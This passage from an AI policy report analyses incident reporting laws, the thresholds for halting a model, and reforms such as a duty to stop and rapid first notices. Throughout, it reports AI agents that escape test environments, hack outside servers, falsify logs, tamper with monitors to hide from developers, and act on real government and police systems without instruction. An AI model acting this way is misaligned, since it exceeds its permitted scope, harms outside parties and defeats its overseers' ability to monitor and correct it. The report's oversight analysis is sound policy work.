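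It is also hard to tell concealment from an honest but incomplete early report. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9 that new evidence showed a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by its agents than the company had disclosed, and gave hijacked public websites as an example (Blumenthal 2026). Bonta alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the company's violations because it has misrepresented them. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked openly with Bonta's office. The July disclosure was incomplete, but OpenAI was still investigating at the time, and an official reading it then couldn't have known whether the company was withholding information or didn't yet have it.

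### When fines produce too many reports

Banking gives a reason for caution about using higher fines to make companies report. Banks in the United States must file a *suspicious activity report* when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The government fines banks that fail to report, but not banks that report innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows mathematically how large fines can make the reports useless under this system.

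In his model, a bank looks at each transaction and gets a signal that is usually right but sometimes wrong. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank then sees the following.

| | Looks suspicious | Looks innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

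If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transactions, half of its reports concern real laundering, and the government can concentrate on them. If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, only one report in ten concerns real laundering. The government already knew that one transaction in ten was laundering, so it learns nothing from the reports. Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects a transaction, so the government can't tell the strong reports from the weak ones.

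The bank's choice depends on the fine. Of the 820 innocent-looking transactions, 10 are laundering, so the chance that any one of them is laundering is $\beta_0 = 10/820$, or about 1.2%. Let $I_0$ be the chance that the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, $F$ the fine, and $c$ the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even an innocent-looking transaction if the expected fine is greater than the cost of filing:

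$$\beta_0 \, I_0 \, F > c$$

In the model, with a filing cost of $100 and a 20% chance of discovery, the bank reports every transaction once the fine passes $41,000. If the fine is below a much lower threshold, the bank doesn't check its transactions at all. Raising the fine therefore makes the reports more informative up to a point, and then makes them uninformative. The government prosecutes as much laundering when banks report everything as when they report nothing.

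When a crime becomes more harmful, the government investigates harder, which raises $I_0$. If $I_0$ doubles to 40%, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of only $20,500. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the harm rises, and that the US government probably made a mistake by raising them after the terrorist attacks of 2001. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report to make them more selective about filing.

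The American figures fit the theory reasonably well. Fines for failing to file these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions to avoid trouble, whether or not they were suspicious. But the agency levied its first fines for failing to file three years after prosecutions peaked. Other fines and restitution payments had been rising since 1996, which supports the theory, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed.

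Other countries' experience is mixed. Meinzer (2025), in *Know your red flags*, describes how filings rose sharply after record fines and the authorities' workload grew. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that most of the countries they compared received more reports of lower quality, but that the Netherlands received fewer and better ones, which they attribute to differences in legal institutions and culture. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared how reporting changed at Italian banks after an inspection with how it changed at banks that weren't inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Inspections may therefore be a safer way to improve reporting than higher fines.

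The same inequality applies to an AI developer that has seen something odd and doesn't know whether the law requires a report. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the event qualifies and a 10% chance that the authority would find out. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of a fine.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine for staying silent |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $20,000 |
| $3 million (New York, repeat violation) | $60,000 |
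| €600 million (EU, for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion) | €12 million |

The fines in California and New York are too small to make developers report everything, so underreporting is a greater danger there than overreporting. A developer could easily spend $20,000 on lawyers for one doubtful case, and a report might also lead to a lawsuit or a halt. The EU fines are large enough to encourage defensive filing, though regulators rarely impose the maximum. New York's proposed fines of $3 million a day could have a similar effect, because a developer that failed to report for 30 days could owe up to $90 million.

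Even if AI developers reported too much, they would file fewer reports than banks do. If five developers each had 80 reportable events in a year, the authorities would receive 400 reports, whereas American institutions were filing hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports by 2004. An official could phone the developer about each one, so the model's assumption that a report can't convey degrees of suspicion would not hold. But New York's new office had only one full-time employee in September 2026, so even 400 reports could be too many to check properly.

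Reports from the public may be a bigger burden, because anyone can use the channel that SB 53 requires OES to set up. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to weigh the reliability of each group of reporters against the resources needed to process its reports.

### Reports from staff, victims and the public

Other people can reveal an incident that a developer has missed or hidden. Another government agency did so in the Cruise case, and the victim was the first to notice the break-in in the Hugging Face attack. Victims can report harm outside the company, but they rarely know which model caused it. Members of the public can recognize a chatbot's dangerous answer, but they can't tell when a model manipulates its developer's logs. If a company doesn't report an internal incident, an employee is the person most likely to reveal it.

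The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examines how far the law protects employees who report to the authorities. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has failed to report a critical safety incident, or has missed the 24-hour deadline, can tell the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. It isn't clear who belongs to this smaller group, which could be read to include anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

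Large developers must also have an internal channel for these employees to raise concerns anonymously. They must update the employee monthly and their board quarterly. This could help with slow problems, such as weak monitoring that managers have ignored, but quarterly board updates are too infrequent to help in an emergency.

The protection has several weaknesses for catching missed reports:

- It covers employees but not contractors or outside evaluators, although frontier developers often use both to test their models for dangerous behavior. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors, and it also protects people who report a danger to a single person.
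- The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating. An employee who sues can win damages and a court order, and the employer then has to prove that it had other reasons for its actions.
- An employee has to believe, with reasonable cause, that the developer broke the law or that a catastrophic risk exists. A danger to 49 people is not enough for a catastrophic risk.

The narrow definition of an incident therefore discourages reports from employees as well as companies. After OES said that the Hugging Face attack didn't require a report, an OpenAI engineer would have found it harder to claim reasonable cause for revealing it as a missed report.

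Employees also usually can't know that their company has missed California's ordinary 15-day deadline until it has passed, and because the reports are confidential, they may not know even then. The Institute sees one benefit in this, since it gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they have filed, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily.

An employee's report may also reach an office that can do little with it. Protected reports about catastrophic risk go to the attorney general or a federal authority, while the developer's own reports go to OES. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Nobody has to compare the two sets of reports, though comparing them would be the simplest way to find a missing report.

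### Audits and published promises

An outside auditor could look for incidents in the developer's own records, but SB 53 does not require such an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and that the state will probably pursue only fairly egregious cases. Before the law passed, Bommasani and colleagues recommended independent checks. They also noted that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for legal protection to do it.

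California has started to build an auditing system. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In November his administration recommended that the state require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendation is not yet law. An auditor's usefulness also depends on its access. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face attack, had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, and Blumenthal wrote that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

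Developers have published little about how they would notify a government. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Two of the companies had made narrower promises. Anthropic had pledged to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level, and Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims" to share information with authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises concern what a model can do, so neither would necessarily lead to a report when a model misbehaves.

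Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how they use the agreement. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have a legal duty, aimed mainly at controlling information, to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, told the Institute that it has a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies, but this is also self-reported.

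These findings describe what companies had published before SB 53 took effect, and a company may have a good internal procedure that it doesn't publish. But they show that outsiders had almost nothing to hold the companies to.

Where developers do publish commitments, outsiders can check them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the safety framework that the law requires, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that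 it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments, remains the foundation of its approach. But the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just demonstrated.

The Midas Project had made an earlier complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the group had misread its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either complaint.

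The Midas Project could make both complaints by comparing one public document with others. Neither complaint is about a missed incident report, and nobody outside the government can check incident reports this way, because SB 53 keeps them confidential. If OpenAI had failed to file a required report, the Midas Project could not have shown this by comparing public documents.

### What California's first summary can show

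The first annual summary from OES, due on January 1, 2027, can show whether developers filed any reports in the law's first year, and perhaps what kinds of incidents they reported. If it includes a case of a model deceiving its developer, other companies will learn that at least one developer thought the condition of increased catastrophic risk was met.

The summary can't show how many incidents the developers missed or kept to themselves. A count of zero could mean that nothing reportable happened, that developers read the definition as narrowly as OES did in August, or that somebody broke the law. Comparing the count with the 80 cases in Bonta's lawsuit wouldn't show which explanation is right, because most of those cases probably weren't reportable. The summary also can't show that the reports were accurate, since OES has no duty to check them against a developer's logs.

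OES could publish how long after each incident the report arrived, because its form asks for the incident date, but the law doesn't require it to. Because so few developers are covered, OES may also leave out dates and details that would identify a company.

Starting on the same date, the attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports. If it mentions employees who complained of unreported incidents and the OES summary lists few or none, that would be the first public evidence that developers were not reporting incidents.

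## How sure must a decision-maker be before halting on a report?

An official who waits until a report is certainly true may halt too late to prevent harm. Doctors have the same problem when they suspect a serious disease but can't yet be sure. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm the treatment could cause and how much it could prevent.

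The American doctors Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula in the 1970s. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended it to deciding when to order another test first. The same reasoning works for halting an AI model.

### The rule

Suppose an official has received an incident report and can either halt the model or leave it running. The decision depends on four quantities:

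- $p$, the probability that the report describes a real emergency
- $C$, the cost of the halt
- $L$, the loss if the emergency runs its course
- $f$, the share of that loss a halt can still prevent

If the official leaves the model running, the expected loss is $pL$. If the official halts it, society pays $C$ whether or not the emergency is real. If it is real, the halt also comes too late to prevent part of the loss, $(1-f)L$. Halting is therefore better when

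$$C + p(1-f)L < pL$$

Subtracting $p(1-f)L$ from both sides leaves $C < pfL$, and dividing by $fL$ gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C}{f \times L}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold the evidence must meet. It is higher when a halt is more expensive and lower when more harm can still be prevented.

The medical formula is equivalent. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ the net harm of treating a healthy one. For a halt, $H$ is $C$ and $B$ is $fL - C$, so the threshold is again $C/(fL)$. The paper also gives a version with a weight for how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. Two patients with the same test results can therefore both rationally have different thresholds.

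### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One report in 50 describes a real emergency, so $p$ is 2%. A halt costs 1 unit, an emergency that runs its course costs 20, and a halt can still prevent half of that loss. The bar is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 20} = 10\%$$

The report alone falls well short, so the official should leave the model running and look for more evidence.

Suppose an independent signal, such as a warning from another company whose servers the model may have entered, appears in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of cases where there is no emergency. The table applies these rates to 1,000 reports.

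| | Signal appears | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No emergency | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

When the signal appears, the chance of a real emergency is 18 in 67, or about 27%. This is above the threshold for halting, so the official should halt, even though nearly three in four of these halts will be mistaken. If a halt could prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 50% and the same evidence would not justify halting.

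The result depends heavily on how rare real emergencies are. If only one report in 1,000 were real, the same signal would raise $p$ to just 1.8%. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* gives an extreme case where a test that correctly clears 99% of healthy donations would still produce 139,000 false alarms a year and about four true positives. The signal also has to be independent of the report. If both come from the same faulty monitor, the signal adds no evidence.

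A starting point of 2% probably suits tips from the public better than a developer's own report. A company that admits its model deleted log entries is very likely telling the truth, since it has little reason to invent this. But $p$ is the probability of an emergency, so the official still has to judge whether a model that deletes log entries is about to do something much worse.

Halting an internal test could cause far smaller losses than halting a public service. If the losses were a tenth as large, the threshold in the example would fall from 10% to 1%, and the report alone would be enough to justify a halt. But the authorities that receive reports have the least power to order a halt when a model is unreleased.

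### How delay raises the bar

Delay reduces $f$. If harm accrues evenly over 60 hours, a halt at hour $t$ can still prevent the share

$$f = 1 - \frac{t}{60}$$

until hour 60, after which it prevents nothing. The next table keeps the cost of 1 and the loss of 20.

| Hour of the halt | Share of the loss still preventable | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 24 | 60% | 8.3% |
| 36 | 40% | 12.5% |
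| 48 | 20% | 25% |
| 54 | 10% | 50% |
| 57 | 5% | 100% |
| 72 | 0% | No evidence is enough |

A 27% probability of an emergency justifies a halt until about hour 49. After hour 57, a halt isn't justified even if the emergency is certain, because halting would do more harm than it prevented.

Harm seldom builds up at a steady rate. A password thief may take the most valuable passwords first, so a halt at hour 24 might prevent much less than 60% of the harm. An attack that spreads from one network to others may do most of its damage late, so the same halt could prevent much more. The official also has to leave out harm that has already happened. OpenAI's alert of July 19 came too late to protect Hugging Face, so $f$ was zero for that theft, but a halt could still protect OpenAI's own systems.

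Checking a report takes time too. The 1980 paper gives doctors two thresholds. They should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between the two. For an official, the main drawback of a test is the harm that accrues while waiting for the result. If a report arrives at hour 24 and the check takes 12 hours, a 27% probability still exceeds the 12.5% needed to justify a halt at hour 36. If the check takes 30 hours, the probability needed has risen to 50% by the time the result arrives, so 27% is no longer enough.

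A short pause during the check can solve this problem. Suppose the cost of 1 unit buys a ten-day halt and each hour costs the same, so that 12 hours cost 0.05. If the emergency is real, pausing for those 12 hours prevents a fifth of the loss, or 4 units, provided that the check then confirms the emergency and the halt continues. The check does so 90% of the time, so the bar for the short pause is

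$$\frac{0.05}{0.9 \times 4} \approx 1.4\%$$

The report alone, at 2%, exceeds the threshold. The assumption that losses from a pause rise evenly over time is reasonable for a training run, which engineers can save and resume. It is less reasonable for a service that hospitals use, because the first hour of an outage may be the most dangerous.

### Whose costs and whose losses?

$C$ and $L$ must be in the same unit, which means putting a price on deaths, and governments set very different prices. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026), a study of volcano warnings, cites official values of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Suppose an emergency would kill 50 people, and a halt would cost $60 million and could still prevent half the deaths. The probability of an emergency needed to justify the halt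 is about 19% with the American value and about 89% with New Zealand's, so officials in the two countries could read the same report and reach opposite decisions.

The harm from a halt is just as open to dispute. A developer will count its lost sales, but customers who switch to a rival's model for a week may lose very little, while a clinic with no substitute may lose a lot. A halt can also lead to deaths.

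A halt often burdens different people from those it protects. Ardid and colleagues describe this at Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. Closing the island costs tour operators and visitors money, while a missed eruption mainly affects the people on the island and the public agencies that respond. With an AI model, a halt mostly burdens customers and the developer, while the victims of a break-in or a weapon may never have used the model.

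Whoever decides may count only part of the losses at stake. A developer that expects to bear a fifth of the loss from a disaster, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, will put $L$ at 4 instead of 20, which raises its bar in the worked example from 10% to 50%. An official may set the bar too low. If the public would blame the official for a disaster but hardly notice the cost of an unnecessary halt, the official might count only a quarter of $C$ and halt at 2.5%. A developer left to decide would therefore probably halt too rarely, and an official who answers for disasters but not for outages could order too many halts.

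### What false alarms do to later warnings

The formula treats each decision separately, but mistaken halts can make people less willing to obey the next one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this with Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. Under the formula, the boy should call whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his calls might then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

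If a fixed share of people ignore every warning, the best threshold for issuing one stays the same, because each ignored warning saves the cost of protection but loses the benefit. The best threshold changes when people comply less because warnings are often false. In one case that Roulston and Smith calculate, protecting against a loss costs 1% of the loss, so the simple rule would set the threshold at 1%. If users are moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half.

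That result holds when forecasters are often highly confident. When confident forecasts are rare and users are quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because those users respond only when forecasters are nearly certain, which is seldom. AI emergencies are probably closer to the second case. Roulston and Smith also admit that nobody understands well how compliance depends on false alarms.

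Evidence from real warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later ones. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant issuing more false alarms. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents mostly thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Survey answers about past behavior are weaker evidence than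 deaths, but death rates also depend on things the first study may not have captured.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. More false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, but only moderately, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

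Few companies develop AI models, and a legal order binds them whether or not they believe it is justified. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses a request, so false alarms should reduce compliance less there than among people deciding whether to shelter in a basement after a warning. False alarms are a greater danger in California and New York, where officials can only ask a developer to stop. A developer that has twice stopped its main product over false alarms will be slow to agree a third time, and may also become slower to report. False alarms also matter inside companies. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so as not to miss anything, and how operators who get many false alarms respond more slowly or not at all.

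### Precaution and mistaken halts

Ardid and colleagues make a strong case for acting on weak evidence. They tested what would have happened if authorities at several volcanoes had followed a computer forecast, and found that it could have cut losses by 30% to 90% despite many false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecast would have raised 40 false alarms. Closing the summit trails each time would still have been worth it, because closures cost little compared with the losses from the eruption. These estimates are retrospective and assume that people leave when told to, and the Ontake result rests on a single eruption. Ardid and colleagues also find that very low alert thresholds waste money on needless closures.

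Volcanoes also have years of seismic records, which researchers can use to estimate how often an alarm is real. Nobody has such a record for AI incident reports, so any value for $p$ is largely a guess. But waiting for better evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump suddenly, according to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote.

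Irreversible harm strengthens the case for precaution. It raises $L$, because nobody can repair the damage later. It also makes waiting riskier than it looks, because an official can lift a mistaken halt once more evidence arrives but can't recall a released pathogen. If the loss in the worked example were 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold for halting would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and nearly any credible report would meet it.

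But this argument lets anyone justify halting any model on any rumor by imagining a large enough disaster. Rumors are easy to start, and a company could use one to take a competitor offline. The best defense is probably to ask for a specific account of how the reported event would lead to the disaster, and to give $p$ a very low value when there isn't one.

When the US government forced Anthropic's two new models offline in June 2026, the company argued that the halt was a mistake because the exposed flaws were minor and attackers could have used another model instead. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that $L$ was small and $f$ close to zero. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to consider a model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what society already accepts from earlier technology. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its conclusion, but the government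 never published a reason that outsiders could weigh against it.

Anthropic's objection is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. If a model is copying itself to outside servers, it should not be allowed to continue just because similar models exist elsewhere. Stopping that model prevents whatever it was about to do, so $f$ can be high even when rival models are just as capable.

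Governor Newsom's proposed shutdown power would require compelling evidence, which is a sensible standard for taking a widely used service offline. If the state applied it equally to an internal test, officials would need nearly the same proof even though stopping a test causes little disruption. The proposal also requires officials to use the least restrictive measure. A less restrictive measure has a lower $C$ and so needs less evidence, but this requirement helps only if officials may also accept weaker evidence for such a measure.

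## How could reporting rules be changed so that reports help to stop a system?

California may soon cut its ordinary reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours. Reports would arrive sooner, but that doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the event, nobody reads the report overnight, or the developer keeps the model running in the meantime. Six other changes would address these gaps. Officials, companies and researchers have proposed most of them in some form since the break-ins of 2026.

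### Stop first, report afterwards

A law could require a developer to suspend a test or training run once its staff confirm a listed event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test environment. It would work like this:

1. Staff suspend the run and save the model and the test environment as evidence.
2. The developer reports what happened and what it has fixed.
3. An official or outside auditor checks the fix, then lifts or extends the halt.
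4. If nobody responds by a set date, the halt lapses.

This removes the delay between confirming an event and stopping the agent, which would otherwise keep running while lawyers debate a definition or a report waits to be read. Participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The developer would also have a reason to report promptly and fully, because it couldn't restart the agent until it had.

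The nearest existing model is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. Three US agencies published it on October 16, 2026: the standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The guidance asks companies to adopt shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls and broken or tampered monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also says companies should check that their monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. But only the company's own leadership has to be satisfied with the risk before a run resumes, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. A mandatory version would let someone outside the company decide whether the run can resume.

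California's recent recommendations would require large developers to show that they can shut down their models, which they would need to be able to do under any duty to stop. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wants a pause mechanism in national law, according to The Next Web.

A duty to stop could put developers who monitor carefully at a disadvantage, because they would repeatedly lose days of work while a rival with weak monitoring would confirm few events and seldom have to stop. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with laws that require reports only when a company has carried out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all. The remedy is to set minimum standards for monitoring too, and an auditor could check compliance by staging a breach to see whether the monitors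 detect it.

The duty to stop suits internal runs better than public services. If hospitals depend on a model, an automatic shutdown could do more harm than the incident. The law could require a smaller step first, such as cutting off the model's access to outside tools. California's plan allows for this, with several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

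### A first notice within hours

A developer could send a short notice within hours and the full report later. To be useful for a halt, the notice would need to give:

- the model involved and whether it is still running
- what it has reached or damaged so far
- any outside organizations that may be affected
- the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions

Arnold and Llerena suggest a two-stage report of this kind when rapid reporting would interfere with containing the incident. A simple notice would come first, and the thorough report would follow once the event is over or when officials ask for it. California's recommendations would keep a 24-hour limit for "imminent catastrophic risks", Newsweek reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in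 October, went further and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

A first notice shortens filing time. It can also shorten the time spent judging the event if the law lets a company mark the notice "unconfirmed" and settle the legal question later.

Lawyers will worry about what the notice admits. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The worry is realistic, since California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's own count of incidents against it. A law could bar courts from treating the first notice as evidence of fault, while still letting them use the company's logs and full report. Prosecutors would lose little evidence, because the notice is short.

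Arnold and Llerena doubt that most incidents need such speed. They would reserve rapid reports for the few most severe events, and they think many others, including the Hugging Face attack, could be reported more slowly so that engineers can concentrate on containment. This argument is good when the developer has already stopped the model, but weak while the model is still running. The deadline could be a few hours if the model is still running and several days if the developer has stopped it. This would give developers another reason to stop a model early.

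### A 60-hour incident, replayed

An invented case shows how much a duty to stop and a first notice could achieve together. During a hacking test, an agent escapes its test environment at 8:00 on Monday and starts copying data from other companies' servers. It finishes 60 hours later, at 20:00 on Wednesday. The comparison assumes that:

- the agent copies data at a steady rate
- staff confirm the escape at hour 12, whichever rule applies
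- the agent falsified logs to hide from its developer, and the company accepts that this materially increased catastrophic risk (otherwise California's present rule would probably require no report)
- without a duty to stop, staff leave the test running while they investigate, as OpenAI's responders did on June 27
- officials read reports from 9:00 each morning and cannot order a halt, but the company agrees to stop four hours after an official reads the report

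Under the changed rules, the company must stop the test within one hour of confirming the escape and send a first notice within four.

| Rule | Report or notice filed | Official reads it | Test stops | Share of theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present California rule, filed on the last day | Hour 372 | Hour 385 | After the theft is complete | 0% |
| Present California rule, filed 24 hours after confirmation | Hour 36 | Hour 49 | Hour 53 | 12% |
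| First notice only | Hour 16 | Hour 25 | Hour 29 | 52% |
| Duty to stop and first notice | Hour 16 | Hour 25 | Hour 13 | 78% |

If the full report is due 72 hours after confirmation, it arrives at hour 84, on Thursday evening, and the test stays off until someone has checked it.

With both changes in force, the test stops three hours before the notice goes out. The notice is still useful because an official can ask on Tuesday morning whether every copy of the agent has stopped and whether the company has warned the server owners.

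Under the present rule, a company that stopped voluntarily at hour 13 would also prevent 78% of the theft. The duty to stop helps only with developers that would not have stopped voluntarily.

The result also depends heavily on when staff confirm the escape. If they confirmed it at hour 48, the duty to stop would prevent only 18% of the theft, and if they confirmed it at hour 59 or later, it would prevent none. OpenAI's alert came far too late for either change to have protected Hugging Face, unless that change had also applied to the warning signs in May and June.

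### Triggers that don't wait for harm

A reporting duty that covered warning signs would have to depend on what a model did, not on the harm that followed. Staff can establish from logs that an agent left its test environment, gained administrator control or disabled a monitor, which is easier than establishing that catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

Hugging Face's chief executive asked on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reports. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53. It wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as behavior that might let a model get past another organization's security and compromise that organization's confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53's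 predecessor and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

The federal guidance is broader. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

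The table applies three definitions to real and invented events. An event that causes a death or injury could change the first column.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hacking test pass messages through a shared service (June 2026) | No | No | Probably |
| Agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | No, according to OES | Yes | Yes |
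| An Anthropic model submits test forms to a live government website (May and August 2026) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| During a test, an outsider's hidden instructions make an agent steal a bank's data | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A person steals a model's weights | No | No | No |

In the third case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The event did no serious damage, but a regulator would want to know that a model had moved from a practice environment to a real one without being told to.

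No definition in the table covers every case. OpenAI's definition would have missed the June warning, because the agents were still inside OpenAI's systems. The federal definition excludes an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. That makes sense for studying a model's own tendencies but not for deciding whether to stop it, because the theft of data harms the owner just as much when a person ordered it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of theft of model weights and loss of control even without harm, and of unexpected events that show dangerous capabilities or security failures.

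Broad reporting triggers could bring in more reports than the office can handle. Arnold and Llerena say a broad category is reasonable as long as each report is short. They also want the office to have rulemaking powers, so that it can stop asking for reports on events it already understands well. The federal guidance suggests scoring incidents by severity, according to National Law Review.

How the office sorts reports therefore matters. In the Carnegie study, Scott Singer and his co-authors count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined OES. The office could phone the developer at once if a model is still running and has reached an outside system or tampered with a monitor, read other incident reports the same day, and review near misses in monthly batches. A near miss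 in which a monitor failed should probably be handled sooner, since the developer may not see the next event at all.

### Reports from victims, hosts and testers

A developer can't report an incident it hasn't detected. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The piece also says that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

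A law could therefore require some outsiders to report as well. A victim would send the times and network addresses of an attack to the office that receives developers' reports. At the office's request, every frontier developer would have to check whether any of its agents had been active at those addresses and answer within a day. Cloud companies would do the same for machines they rent out. An outside tester who saw an agent escape would notify the office directly.

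The best argument for this is that the victim's evidence is more reliable. The victim's server writes its own log, which the agent usually can't alter, while agents have tampered with their developers' monitors. An official could check the developer's account against the victim's log.

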